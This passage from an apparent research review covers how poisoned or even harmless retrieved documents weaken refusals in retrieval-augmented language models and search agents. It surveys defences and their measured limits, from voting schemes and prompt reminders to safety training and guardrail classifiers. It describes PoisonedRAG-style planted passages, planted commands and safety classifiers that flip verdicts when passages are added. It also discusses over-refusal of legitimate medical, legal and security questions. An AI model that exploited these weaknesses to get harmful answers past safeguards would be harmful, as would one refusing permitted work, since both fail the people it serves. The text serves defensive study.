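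| Helpfulness outweighs safety | Baseline | Raised | Slightly raised | Little change |
| Document supplies knowledge | Baseline | Raised | Little change | Little change |
| Long prompt weakens refusal | Baseline | Raised | Raised by a similar amount | Raised by a similar amount |
| Related text draws out knowledge | Baseline | Raised | Raised | Little change |
| Tools and agent instructions | Baseline | No change, as there are no tools | No change | No change |
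| Result from Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Baseline | Highest in all five models | Clearly raised in one model | Lowest in all five models |

The explanation that documents supply the model with knowledge fits this experiment best. It remains the main explanation for documents that contain the answer, but it can't account for Qwen's result with on-topic articles or for the harm that followed pages opposing the behaviour. In those cases, related text may draw out the model's own knowledge, at least for some models. Length is not a sufficient cause, though it may add to the others. Tool descriptions remain a good explanation for some of the loss of refusals in agents, but they are irrelevant to retrieval without tools.

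The two ideas from Wei and colleagues are harder to judge. In its simplest form, mismatched generalisation predicts that any document should weaken refusal, but random documents did not. However, the instruction used with random documents encouraged models to decline, and safety training might fail only when there is relevant text to summarise. Competing objectives can fit almost any result, depending on the weights assumed for helpfulness and safety, so it needs tests that change only the instruction.

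None of these studies measured refusal scores for harmful questions with poisoned documents. Pan and colleagues measured refusal scores for tool descriptions. Maskey and colleagues changed models' internal representations while the prompt contained harmful passages, but they did so to stop models from refusing harmless questions.

A direct test would compute refusal scores for the same harmful questions under all four document conditions. If the document only supplied knowledge, harmful answers would increase while the refusal score stayed the same. If it also weakened refusal, the score would fall. Researchers would have to recompute the refusal direction for prompts with documents, since the direction computed from bare questions may no longer be accurate. They would also need to score a harmless question with each set of documents, because harmful text in a poisoned document could by itself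 raise the score, even as the model became more willing to answer.

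## Defences and how well they have been tested

Operators can defend against poisoned documents by controlling what enters the corpus, screening retrieved passages, adding safety reminders to the prompt or filtering the answers. Developers can also train models differently. Researchers have tested many of these measures, but mostly against attacks that cause false answers or inject commands. Success in those tests doesn't show that a defence would stop a model from passing on a harmful answer it finds in a document.

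The survey by Mu and colleagues classes 14.9% of the literature on RAG security as work on general defence frameworks and 10.4% as work on privacy protection. The defences it places at the output stage, such as differential privacy, keep a system from leaking private records but do not address harmful answers.

### Control of the corpus

Solanki and colleagues presented both an attack on a rule base for military drones and a defence against it. Each legitimate rule belongs to one of three categories: workflow, rules of engagement or capability. The poisoned rules mixed vocabulary from all three so that they would match any command. The defence turns each retrieved rule into a vector and flags the rule if its vector lies outside the range of the legitimate rules or is about equally far from all three categories. It then deletes flagged rules from the corpus.

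This kept every poisoned rule out of the model's context, even when poisoned rules made up 25% of the corpus, and added only 7 milliseconds per command. Two general methods for finding outliers, K-Means and Isolation Forest, did much worse, with F1 scores of 0.684 and 0.703. (F1 combines the share of poisoned rules caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.)

The result may not apply to other attacks, because the detector relies on a feature that the same team built into its poisoned rules. Most corpora also lack such tidy categories. Solanki and colleagues measured whether poisoned rules reached the model, but not whether the model then produced anything harmful.

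Removing harmful documents can't solve the whole problem, because harmless ones also made some models less safe. An and colleagues found that 9.2% of Llama-3-8B's responses were unsafe when it answered with retrieved documents. A perfect filter that replaced every harmful set of documents with a safe one would lower this only to roughly 7.9%, assuming the model then responded to all questions as it did to those with safe sets.

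The same filter would be worth more in a poisoned corpus. If a fifth of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and the unsafe rates after harmful and safe sets stayed at 31.5% and 7.9%, the overall rate would be

0.2 × 31.5% + 0.8 × 7.9% = 12.6%

and the filter would remove 4.7 points. Operators of search agents have less control, because their corpus is the web.

### Screening searches and passages

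*SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested how two simple filters affected harmful output. (The method is unrelated to Dong and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) One filter skipped any search whose query a safety judge considered unsafe. The other removed unsafe documents from the results. The agents used Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and answer factual questions.

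Neither filter helped much. Without a filter, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The rate was 31.1% with the query filter and 35.2% with the document filter. For the smaller agent, the rates were 63.5%, 55.3% and 62.1% respectively. The filters had little effect on the larger agent's accuracy on factual questions, so their main drawback was the extra calls to a judge.

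Zhan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 across the agents between unsafe searching and harmful output, but the query filter reduced harmful output only slightly. If the searches had caused most of the harm, blocking them should have prevented more of it. Some requests may be more likely to produce both an unsafe query and a harmful answer, and a model whose search is blocked can still answer from memory.

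The document filter had little to remove, however, because Wikipedia contains few harmful answers and nobody had planted any. Its poor result therefore does not show that screening would fail against poisoned documents. Testing that would require a corpus with known harmful answers, and counts of the harmful answers the filter missed and the legitimate documents it removed.

### Isolating passages and counting votes

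Another approach accepts that some poisoned passages will get through and limits how much each can affect the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call their version RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. With k passages in groups of ω, the number of groups is

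m = ⌈k / ω⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A poisoned passage can affect only the answer from its own group.

Suppose a user asks for the world's highest mountain and the system retrieves ten passages, which the model reads one at a time. Six lead it to answer "Everest", three contain no answer, and a poisoned one leads it to answer "Fuji". In a simple vote that ignores empty answers, Everest wins six to one. If the model had read all ten together, the poisoned passage might have caused it to disregard the others.

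Counting whole answers would treat "Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different, so RobustRAG uses one of two other methods. The first extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and gives them to the model to write a final answer without the passages. The second combines the model's predictions from each group of passages as it chooses each word.

In this example, the keyword version needs 11 calls to the model, one for each of the ten passages and one for the final answer, while ordinary RAG needs one. Grouping the passages in pairs would reduce the number to six, but the poisoned passage would then affect one of five answers instead of one of ten. Solanki and colleagues rejected RobustRAG for their drones partly because of the extra calls.

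For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that RobustRAG's answer will stay correct whatever a limited number of malicious passages contain. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. They could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions, mostly assuming that one passage out of ten was malicious. RobustRAG reduced the success rates of actual PoisonedRAG and indirect prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%. None of these tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests.

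A vote protects a factual answer because the honest passages contain the truth and agree with one another. If the user asks for something harmful, and one of the ten passages contains the answer while the other nine are harmless, the model might refuse or report a lack of information nine times and give the harmful answer once. The table shows what different voting rules would do in the two examples.

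| Rule | Mountain question | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refusals and empty answers | Everest wins 6 to 1 | Harmful answer wins 1 to 0 |
| Count refusals and empty answers as votes | Everest wins, with 6 votes of 10 | No answer wins 9 to 1 |
| Ignore them, but require three matching answers | Everest wins | No answer, unless the attacker plants three matching passages |

Counting empty answers as votes would stop the harmful answer, but it would also stop the system from answering any ordinary question that only two or three of the ten passages cover. Requiring several matching answers, which is closer to what RobustRAG does, would protect against a single planted passage, but an attacker could plant several, as Zou and colleagues did with five per question in *PoisonedRAG*. Those passages would have to outnumber the ones that name Everest to change the answer to the mountain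 question, but for the harmful request they would only have to reach the required number, because the other passages contain no competing answer.

Xiang and colleagues say their problem can be solved only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, because they treat the model's own knowledge as missing or unreliable. Refusal depends on what the model learned in safety training, and ordinary passages seldom give a reason to refuse.

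A designer could instead let a single refusal on safety grounds block the answer. This would make harmful answers rarer, but one planted passage that provoked a refusal could then block the answer to an ordinary question. The system would also have to tell refusals on safety grounds from reports that the passage lacked the answer, which the automatic sorting by Indira Saravanan and Fraser sometimes got wrong.

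### Safety reminders in the prompt

Yu and colleagues tested two reminders to agents given harmful requests. In one, they told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before it wrote a search query, and to adjust the query or explain why it could not continue. In the other, they told it to check its answer afterwards for accuracy, relevance and ethical problems. The table gives refusal rates averaged over five models.

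| Test set and agent | No retrieval | Agent | Agent with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: Wikipedia | 97% | 80% | 85% |
| XSTest: web (Agno) | 97% | 78% | 86% |
| XSTest: web (AutoGen) | 97% | 83% | 87% |
| SafeArena: Wikipedia | 84% | 63% | 72% |
| SafeArena: web (Agno) | 84% | 61% | 70% |
| SafeArena: web (AutoGen) | 84% | 60% | 75% |

If r_0 is the refusal rate without retrieval, r_a the agent's rate and r_s its rate with reminders, the share of lost refusals that the reminders restored is

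(r_s − r_a) / (r_0 − r_a)

Averaged over the agents, this is about 36% for XSTest and 50% for SafeArena. The table in Yu and colleagues' paper shows that such prompts had partial success. Refusals rose in 24 of the 30 combinations of model, agent and test set, and fell in six. Yu and colleagues nevertheless list the failure of such prompts among their main findings.

The best result was for Llama-3.2-3B with the AutoGen web agent on SafeArena, where the refusal rate rose from 61% to 82%, the same as without retrieval. This was the only one of the 30 combinations to recover completely, although a few others came within two points. Reminders had almost no effect on Mistral's two web agents on XSTest, where the refusal rate fell by a point in each.

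The refusal rate fell most for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia on XSTest, from 85% to 76%. The two rates have margins of error of 6 and 7 points, so the drop could be chance, especially since it was the largest among 30 comparisons. The agent's average safety score rose slightly, from 4.76 to 4.84 out of 5, so its answers were apparently no more harmful even though it refused less often. A reminder to make a query neutral could have this effect if it led the agent to answer a safer version of the question.

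Reminders look more effective when judged by safety scores as well as refusal rates, because the scores rose in 26 of the 30 combinations. For GPT-4o-mini on SafeArena, all three agents scored 4.46 with reminders, up from between 4.00 and 4.10, but still below the 4.59 the model scored without retrieval.

Reminders add only a few sentences to the prompt. Yu and colleagues tested harmless requests only on an agent without reminders, so it's unclear how many legitimate questions reminders would block. They also didn't test planted harmful documents, and a document with jailbreak framing might counteract a reminder that works with ordinary web pages.

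### Training that separates data from instructions

Wallace and colleagues proposed training for an instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to ignore commands from less trusted parts of its input. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) also describe StruQ, which marks instructions and data with delimiters and special tokens, in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They note that a model not fine-tuned on such markers may not respect them.

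One defence was designed so that operators could add it without retraining a model. It screens the user's message, labels retrieved text as less trusted than the operator's instructions, and checks the answer before delivery. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, it reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 71.4% to 11.3%. With only the best single layer, 38.6% of attacks succeeded, and with an existing guardrail product, 35.1% did. The full defence added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds and had a false positive rate of 4.8%.

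Ahmed and colleagues counted producing harmful content as one of several attack goals, along with leaking or overriding the operator's instructions. Their overall figures therefore include some harmful output. But all the attacks they studied rely on malicious instructions, and they excluded most other jailbreaks.

Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved documents does not address a document that contains an answer but no instruction. In a typical training example, the user asks for a summary of a page that tells the model to do something else, and the model learns to summarise the page and ignore the command. If the user instead asks how to make a weapon and the page describes how, there is no command to ignore, so the model uses the page as information, as it learned to do. Only the model's safety training on the user's request could change this outcome.

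Separation should work better against the planted command in *Phantom*, or the role and response requirements in *Poisoned LangChain*. Even there, labels may not be enough, because Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker largely by style. A researcher could measure how much separation helps with harmful answers by training one copy of a model this way, leaving another unchanged, and giving both the same harmful questions with documents that contain the answers.

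### Training with search included

In addition to their two filters, Zhan and colleagues trained the agent itself to search and answer safely. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training set contained 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 potentially harmful requests, and the agent could search while working on either.

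For factual questions, the score depended on whether the answer was correct. For harmful requests with properly formatted responses, it was

R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × Σ_t 0.9^(t−1) v_t]

F is −1.5 if a safety judge rates the answer unsafe, and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. The sum runs over the agent's searches, and v_t is +1 if query t is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. An unsafe query followed by a harmful answer earns about −0.77. A safe but unhelpful answer without a search earns 0.5, and a safe query followed by a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 earns about 1.5. The agent therefore gains more from offering safe information, such as legal context or an alternative, than from refusing outright.

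The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests, and the last two give the share of correct answers on two sets of factual questions. RRB contains 919 requests from several tests, and WildTeaming contains 500 requests that already use jailbreak framing.

| Version of the model | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
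|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% | 19.7% |
| Search agent without further training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Agent trained only to answer correctly | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| Agent trained for correctness and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% | 39.8% |
| Same training without query scores | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 54.7% | 37.7% |

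Training the agent for correctness alone made it more harmful. Training it for both correctness and safety led to 93% to 99% fewer harmful answers than training for correctness alone, without making it less accurate on factual questions. The agent trained for both was also much safer than the original model without search, so the training did more than reverse the harm from retrieval. The combined training worked less well for the 3-billion-parameter model, where harmful answers fell by 72% on RRB, 76% on StrongREJECT and 45% on WildTeaming.

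Although each query contributed very little to R, scoring the queries helped. Zhan and colleagues tried other weights for the query scores, and every positive weight gave safer and more helpful answers than a weight of zero.

This is by far the largest reduction in harmful output from any of these defences, but the trained agent usually did not search when a request was harmful. It searched on only 21.8% of RRB requests, 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests and 8.5% of WildTeaming requests, compared with 63% to 73% for the agent trained only for correctness. It searched on only about 15 StrongREJECT requests, so the very low harmful rate there is mostly evidence that the agent declines to look for harmful material, not that it handles such material safely after reading it.

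Many RAG systems retrieve documents for every question, so the model cannot avoid them. Before the safety training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 51.0% of StrongREJECT requests when the system always added passages, nearly twice its rate when it could choose whether to search. Testing the trained model with passages always added, using documents that contain the requested answers, would show whether it had learned to resist what it reads. A harmless question could also lead the agent to a poisoned page, a case the training did not include.

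GPT-OSS-20B judged safety both during training and in the final tests. The agent may partly have learned to write answers that this model rates as safe, so a different judge or human readers would provide a better check.

The effect on helpfulness was mixed. Among answers judged safe, average helpfulness rose from 2.24 to 2.65 on StrongREJECT but fell from 2.88 to 2.16 on WildTeaming. The WildTeaming averages cover very different shares of the requests, because only 12.7% of the earlier agent's answers were safe, against 98.1% of the new agent's. Counting unsafe answers as zero gives

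0.127 × 2.88 ≈ 0.37 and 0.981 × 2.16 ≈ 2.12

so the new agent gave far more safe help overall. Trivia questions are a limited test of usefulness, however. They don't show whether the agent would still answer a nurse's question about an overdose or a lawyer's question about how a fraud worked.

### Removing the source direction

If models defer too much to sources, developers could remove the direction in a model's activations that tracks a source's endorsement. Kumar and Chopra tested a version of this to reduce false answers. It lowered agreement with wrong sources by tens of percentage points in four of five open models. It did not work on the fifth, Gemma-4, where the direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but did not reliably control the answer.

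They also checked for damage to other abilities using 300 questions from a general knowledge test and 200 mathematics problems, and detected no loss of accuracy. These samples are too small to rule out a modest loss. If a model answers 70% of 300 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

A more serious drawback could be that the model stops using accurate sources. Kumar and Chopra computed the direction to remove by adding two average changes in activation, one caused by a source endorsing the correct answer and the other by a source endorsing a wrong one. Suppose the first change is (3, 1) and the second is (3, −1). Their sum is (6, 0), so the part they share remains and the difference between them cancels out. Removing this direction should therefore weaken the model's response to both true and false endorsements. A RAG system depends on the model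 responding to accurate sources, so the remedy needs to be tested on questions the model can answer only with the help of an accurate document.

The remedy has not been shown to prevent harmful answers, though it might help protect innocent users from dangerous advice that a page describes as verified. It also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models normally don't have.

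### Filters on answers

Unlike the other defences, a guardrail that checks the finished answer can catch harmful text whether it came from a document or the model's memory. But adding the retrieved documents to the guardrail's input can change its verdict, as She and colleagues found with five classifiers that checked answers.

Classifiers that screened the user's question were even less stable. Across 6,795 harmful questions, adding harmless Wikipedia passages changed an average of 10.9% of verdicts, and 72% of the changes were from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4, a newer safety classifier from Meta, changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, and 90% of those changes were from correct to wrong. So about 22 in every 100 harmful questions got past it only when the passages were added.

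A classifier's stability on harmful questions did not predict its stability on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five classifiers on harmful questions but the most stable of the three Llama Guard models on answers. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that Zhan and colleagues used, was the second most stable on questions and the least stable on answers.

One study tested two remedies. Making GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 points for answers. The smaller GPT-OSS model ran out of space before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases, so it could not be evaluated properly in this mode. The second remedy, telling each classifier to ignore the documents, slightly reduced changed verdicts on answers for all five classifiers. When they screened questions, however, it raised the share of changes that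 were for the worse in four of the five.

A simpler precaution is to give the guardrail only the question and the answer. This avoids the instability, but the guardrail can still miss harmful information that is presented as history or comes with an educational disclaimer, and answers based on an encyclopedia are likely to present it in these ways.

These rates measure consistency, not the share of harmful answers that a guardrail would block in a poisoned system. To measure that share, researchers would have to collect answers that models wrote from poisoned documents, have people label them as harmful or harmless, and count how many of the harmful ones the guardrail blocked. They would also need harmless answers on the same subjects to measure how often it blocks unnecessarily.

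### Over-refusal in medicine, law and security

Stricter defences can make a system refuse harmless questions, which researchers call over-refusal. The problem is greatest where legitimate documents resemble harmful ones. Doctors need texts on lethal doses, lawyers need accounts of how crimes were committed, and security staff need descriptions of malware and software flaws. Filtering such texts out of the corpus would remove much of what these users need.

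When attacks are rare, even a defence with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital's system receives 10,000 questions a day, ten of which involve an attack, and its defence has the 4.8% false positive rate that Ahmed and colleagues reported. It would wrongly flag about 480 harmless questions and correctly flag at most ten attacks, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. A hospital's actual false positive rate could be higher or lower, because Ahmed and colleagues did not measure theirs on medical questions.

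When Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B passages containing harmful text, it refused harmless questions less often in cybersecurity than in medicine or law. Moving from three passages to seven, with the same mixture of harmful and harmless text, increased refusals by about 20% to 25%. The differences between fields are uncertain because the test set had only 75 medical, 75 legal and 90 cybersecurity examples, and only around half of these had harmless questions. Many of the harmful passages were openly criminal instructions, so a toxicology handbook might not have the same effect.

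Attackers can also use poisoned documents to exploit over-refusal. Someone who can't make a medical system give dangerous advice might still be able to stop it from answering by planting text that triggers its safety training. A defence that makes the model more sensitive to harmful text could make this easier.

Maskey and colleagues tried to correct over-refusal by changing the model's activations. They took the average activation for harmless questions that the model answered, subtracted the average for harmless questions that it refused, and added the difference to its activations as it wrote its response. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen1.5-7B. But they chose the layer and strength using part of the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

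They describe the method as preserving legitimate refusals, but they report results after the change only for harmless questions. A direction that moves a model from refusing to answering could also weaken its refusal of harmful requests, much as removing the refusal direction does. They could check this directly on the dataset's 232 test examples with harmful questions.
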